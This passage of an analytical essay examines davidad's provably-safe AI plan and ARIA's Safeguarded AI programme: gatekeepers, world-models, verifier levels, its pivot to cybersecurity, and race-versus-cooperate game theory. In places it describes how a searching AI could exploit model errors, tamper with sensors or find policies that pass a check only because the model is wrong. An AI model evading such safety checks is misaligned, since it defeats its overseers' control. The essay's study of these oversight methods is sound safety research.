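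Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares proposals of this kind with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. The proposals go far beyond such methods, since they are meant to derive very strong guarantees from a formal safety specification. Engineers' safety margins cover steel that is slightly weaker than usual, but not steel that someone has tampered with. An optimizer searching for any policy that passes the check is closer to tampering, so the model has to include the ways its own assumptions could fail. davidad does this for sensors by modelling them as physical objects, so that the checker can reject a policy that would tamper with them. But each object modelled this way makes the model larger, and somebody has to confirm that its description is right.

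The reader who doubted the cost estimate asked how one could build a superhumanly efficient factory that produces robots and prove it safe. The reader thought AI would have to do at least that much to be useful, and found a proof quite implausible. davidad's description of a mask factory on The Cognitive Revolution is a partial answer. One would try to prove only that the factory's robots make masks and nothing else, such as drones, rather than that everything the factory could affect stays safe. This makes the specification much simpler. The proof would still require a model of worn parts, faulty materials and people walking through the building, and the reader's objection was largely about modelling such things.

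Then there is the balance that a commenter asked davidad to demonstrate in a toy example, where a credal set blocks harmful policies and leaves useful ones. Long trajectories make it hard to achieve. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 steps, and scientists know only that the chance of serious harm per step is between 0.001% and 0.1%. At the lower figure the total risk is about 1%. At the upper figure it is

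1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The checker has to use the upper figure, so it rejects a policy that may be acceptable. For the policy to pass, scientists would need enough evidence to lower that figure a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Narrowing the range without evidence would also let the policy pass, but the guarantee would then be worth little. The commenter also noted that whatever searches for the policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, so the search will exploit errors in such ranges.

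### Missing prototypes and faster proofs

Kolly and Segerie's post included a roadmap with early tests, most due in the third quarter of 2023. Researchers were to work out the common modelling language, train language models to write PRISM, and fine-tune one to guide a model checker. They were also to build a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" and then model smart electricity grids in the same way.

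One of the post's two authors later checked the list. Mathematicians were still working on the modelling language, and language models could more or less write PRISM already. Nobody had done the work on guiding a checker, and the author knew of no public version of the Super Mario toy. The author reasoned that if the toy was simple, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, that would have been worth knowing. This lack of prototypes was the author's main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year added that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to be. In 2026 davidad said the work on world-modelling was still nearly all theory, with no tool anyone could try.

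Proof-writing has advanced much faster. The 2023 list also suggested scaling up the process used to build formally verified software such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, which took expert teams years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with many AI agents and consumer subscriptions built a verified stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that others could do the same. But he or she treats it as settled that AI can produce verified mathematics, and examines what it costs and who can afford it.

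*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a larger project that aims to prove that software running language models for many customers at once is correct. A fault in this software could let one customer's queries affect those of another customer on the same processor. The paper quotes the principle behind the project's funding call, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

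This is good evidence for the technical half of the model-checking hypothesis. The objection that nobody would have the patience to write proofs on the scale OAA needs was reasonable in 2022 but is now much weaker. There is less reason to expect that a proof exists for a general policy acting in a rich model of the world than for verified software, which programmers design to be provable.

Advances in automated proof don't make a world-model more accurate. If a proof assistant accepts a theorem about a power grid, the theorem follows from the assumptions, but engineers still have to find out whether transformers fail as rarely as the model assumes. Better search requires a more accurate model, because an AI that can find very difficult proofs is also more likely to find a policy that can be proved safe only because the model is wrong.

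## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme kept, tested and dropped

ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the research programme that davidad developed from his 2022 plan. His thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets out the programme's aims. It centres on what he called a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act on the world only after a small trusted program has checked a proof that the system meets a safety specification.

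The programme had three technical areas, and davidad meant each to refute something sceptics believed. The first would build tools with which specialists could model their own systems and state safety requirements, because sceptics doubted that anyone could specify safety in the real world. The second, machine learning, would train in simulation a controller with a proved safety bound that still outperformed controllers without one, because sceptics claimed that provable systems could never compete. The third would persuade an organization to use such a system in production, because sceptics expected businesses to buy mainstream AI anyway. Davidad wanted a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

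### One domain instead of the whole world

The 2022 world-model had to cover enough of the world to end the acute risk period, whereas the gatekeeper's model covers only what matters for one task. davidad also wanted the first applications to be in areas where scientists already agree on the essentials, small disturbances don't make forecasts unreliable, and the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". A power grid fits these criteria, but they exclude most of what made the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis doubtful, so success in such areas would be weak evidence for the original version. His own list of candidates was less strict than his criteria, and included epidemics and the weather.

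In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the approach more broadly, as a family of proposals that all combine a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. According to the paper, the world-model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

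People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities. This keeps the model readable, but if it allows pedestrians to do anything physically possible, nobody can prove that a moving car is safe.

One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself be able to predict the world well. If so, sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only in the weights of a neural network, and the hypothesis requires one that people can read.

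The list of forbidden outcomes shrank along with the model. In the 2024 thesis, davidad gives as an example the requirement that

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

This keeps the 2022 comparison with inaction but is stricter in one respect, because benefits to some people cannot offset harm to others. An AI that saves fifty people but injures two who would otherwise have been fine still counts as causing harm.

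Nobody now has to write a list that is sufficient for humanity's survival, but a certificate no longer gives any reason to expect that humanity will survive, only that one system in one setting is unlikely to hurt anyone. How easily the specification can be formalised depends heavily on the setting, as the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show. For an AI that translates programs from one programming language into another, the specification is mainly that the old and new programs do the same thing. For an AI that designs climate interventions, it is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy, which is not yet a formal statement.

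The programme also loosened its standard of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where one at least knows how much of the space of situations remains unchecked. At level 7, a test would cover every situation if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much it has covered so far. In a later revision of the programme thesis, davidad widened the machine-learning area to include level 7. This may be acceptable for a supply chain, but it gives up most of the reason for wanting a proof when the system being checked might be looking for a way around the check.

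He also considered checking actions one at a time. Before the main controller acts, a fast verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe state after the action. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. Nobody then has to prove anything about the large network, which makes the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis much easier to satisfy. However, the method needs a safe state to return to, and a plan to transform the world may not have one.

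The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis has no counterpart in the programme. The certificates in the 2024 thesis bound what happens between two moments, but there is no deadline after which the AI stops caring about its reward. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* keeps time limits as an option for operators, who may deploy a system for a fixed period and then shut it down, or switch it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. The purpose is to make the guarantee more reliable and the proof easier. If the world-model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

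(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.01%, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 99% for 100. This is a good argument for short deployments, but it is separate from davidad's original reason, that a short-sighted agent would have less to gain from taking control.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

ARIA planned to award one organization an £18 million grant for the machine-learning area, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It paid a few teams to prepare proposals but stopped the selection close to that deadline.

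davidad explained why in an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR agreed. He now expected many of the capabilities the grant was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested simply stopping.

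This was a sensible reason not to pay for capabilities, and later progress in automated proof supports it. But the area was also meant to test whether a controller with a proved bound could outperform controllers without one on a complex system. A better general-purpose model does not settle that, and the programme has no other project of that size devoted to it.

The change also reversed a precaution. In 2024 davidad wanted the machine-learning work done in secret, with a board reviewing each release, because the work could make AI easier to misuse. By the end of 2025 he hoped AI companies would train their next models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

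ARIA next cancelled its planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the original idea was to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper around one company's AI does little to reduce the risk from a comparable model that anyone can use without a gatekeeper.

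davidad then moved to the role of Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from before its launch, became Programme Director. Her thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. It has two technical areas, tools and applications, and moves the £18 million to tools. Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction: AI progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient to dangerous AI.

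Ammann keeps much of the mathematics. She still wants specifications that limit harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual, models that can represent Knightian uncertainty, and AI that searches for proofs a small trusted program can check. Her thesis has no deadline for the AI either.

Two of her qualifications matter for the original hypotheses. She expects that verification in climate science, epidemiology and economics may have to aim for consistency where correctness is out of reach. A consistent model can still be wrong, so consistency falls well short of what the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis requires. She also writes that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The checker does not depend on a trustworthy AI, but AI also helps people write the models and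 specifications, and the proof would not catch a subtle error in those.

### Why cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, offered £20 million for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The argument is that attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. But an attack over a network works by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend, so if engineers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no such state to find.

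This domain is where davidad's hypotheses are easiest to satisfy, because engineers designed the systems that have to be modelled. Even so, ARIA notes that the behaviour of processors is often specified only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities are discovered when two implementations behave differently. The argument also doesn't cover deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that attacks involving none of these account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

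The main obstacle to formal verification had been the labour it required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. ARIA cites a benchmark in which ordinary language models, given only a formal specification, had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this, but on 27% in Lean.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, and then an independent team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders review the attackers' report and choose the next target with ARIA. The attackers can look for whatever the specification or the list of threats leaves out, so these exercises are the closest the programme comes to testing davidad's claim that a failed hypothesis would become apparent before deployment. If the attackers break a component whose proof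 is valid, they have found the kind of gap that a model checker cannot detect. But a plan for the whole world can't be attacked repeatedly in a laboratory the way software can.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first were due to begin on 1 September, so they could complete one full cycle and part of a second by December.

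### Who would have to agree

The political half of the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds only if enough strategically important people prefer this method to the alternatives early enough. Critics object that a provably safe AI will cost more and do less, so whoever adopts it will lose to someone who doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that developers have to repeat thorough testing for every new model, whereas they can reuse a specification and a verification method. This is true within a domain. A good model of a power grid, for example, would serve for many generations of controllers. But each new domain needs its own model and audit, so reuse saves less for a general-purpose AI than for a grid controller.

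They also accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally. davidad said on The Cognitive Revolution that his premise from 2022 to 2025 was that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would follow his method or an equivalent one. Certificates could help enforce such an agreement because rivals can check them without trusting each other, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. However, a certificate covers only one system, so it cannot rule out a second, uncertified system in another data centre.

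In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, davidad modelled the choice as a game between two players. Each can use AI only with safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over, or race ahead with mainstream AI. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out well, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. He assumed a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with the safe method. A safe player has only a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival, and losing to a mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 0.1. The safe period lasts ten years, during which safe AI earns 16.9% of what unconstrained AI would. One player's expected payoffs are then:

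| | Other player is safe | Other player races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does better by matching the other, cooperating if the other cooperates and racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable, so each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these payoffs, a side should cooperate only if the other is more than about 57% likely to cooperate.

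The value of the safe path, before the small risk of an accident, is

a(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where a is the share earned in the meantime, T is the number of years, and γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each later year. For ten years γᵀ is about 0.60, so most of the 0.66 comes from what happens afterwards. Even if safe AI earned nothing for a decade, cooperating with a cooperative rival would still be worth 0.59, against 0.50 for racing. On this model the cost objection is therefore weaker than it looks. But the model's players can wait, while a company with investors and debts may not survive ten lean years.

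The result is much more sensitive to how dangerous people think mainstream AI is. If they put the chance of an accident below about 34%, racing is the better choice even against a cooperative rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. davidad thought people currently expected the safe path to take 30 years and earn 3% of the value, and hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. At those figures, even with a 50% chance of an accident, cooperating beats racing by only about 0.53 to 0.50.

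By 2026 davidad had concluded that a coordinated slowdown was no longer viable, although he still thought the technology feasible. One reason was a Reuters report in late 2025 of a huge Chinese effort to make advanced chips without machines from ASML, the Dutch company on which the industry depends. He argued that, whether or not the effort works, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that they will not agree to slow down. The other reason was that people see AI as less dangerous than they did around 2024, so some companies and governments would rather race than have everyone slow down. He also thinks the plan would have had to be ready by now. In 2022 he had predicted that it would take five to ten years, while one sceptic, Connor Leahy, guessed 30 to 60.

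Davidad's estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%. His model uses a slightly different quantity, the chance of an accident. If that were 5%, racing against a cooperative rival would be worth about 0.94, and cooperating 0.66. Optimism about alignment thus removes much of the incentive for the agreement his plan needed. He still thinks a narrower deal is possible, in which the United States and China offer their most capable models only to vetted organizations, because both countries could keep racing. A serious accident might also change people's minds.

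Davidad now expects many AIs to be aligned because he thinks learning from human writing makes models slightly good, the right further training makes them better, and misaligned products sell badly. Gabriel Alfour, who debated him in January 2026 about the underlying idea of a natural concept of goodness, sharply disagrees.

In 2022, davidad wanted the proofs to make an untrusted AI usable. He now wants them to let aligned AIs prove things to one another and form a coalition against rogue ones.

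### What exists in December 2026

The first application projects have produced models and plans. In ARIA's featured example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's account does not include a controller with a proved safety bound. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes a database engine and a query language, both already released, that resemble parts of ARIA's planned toolkit. HASH had been developing this technology for years, and says it would like to add probabilistic safety proofs.

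The theory teams are writing a common definition of the languages for world-models, specifications and certificates. davidad described it as hundreds of pages long and due in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a "dissertation-length definition" as the intended output. Several of the projects working on it had closed by then, including one led by Kosoy, who co-invented infra-Bayesianism.

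Kolm, the programme's proof assistant, is mainly a database. Many AI agents can add to a large proof at the same time, and Kolm checks each piece as it arrives. davidad reasons that future gains will come more from huge numbers of AIs working together than from a single brilliant one. Kolm will also accept proofs that Lean has already checked. The early code was on GitHub when he described Kolm in 2026.

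He expects useful world-modelling tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is also due to finish, so anyone who wants to try them on a power grid will probably have to do it without ARIA's funding.
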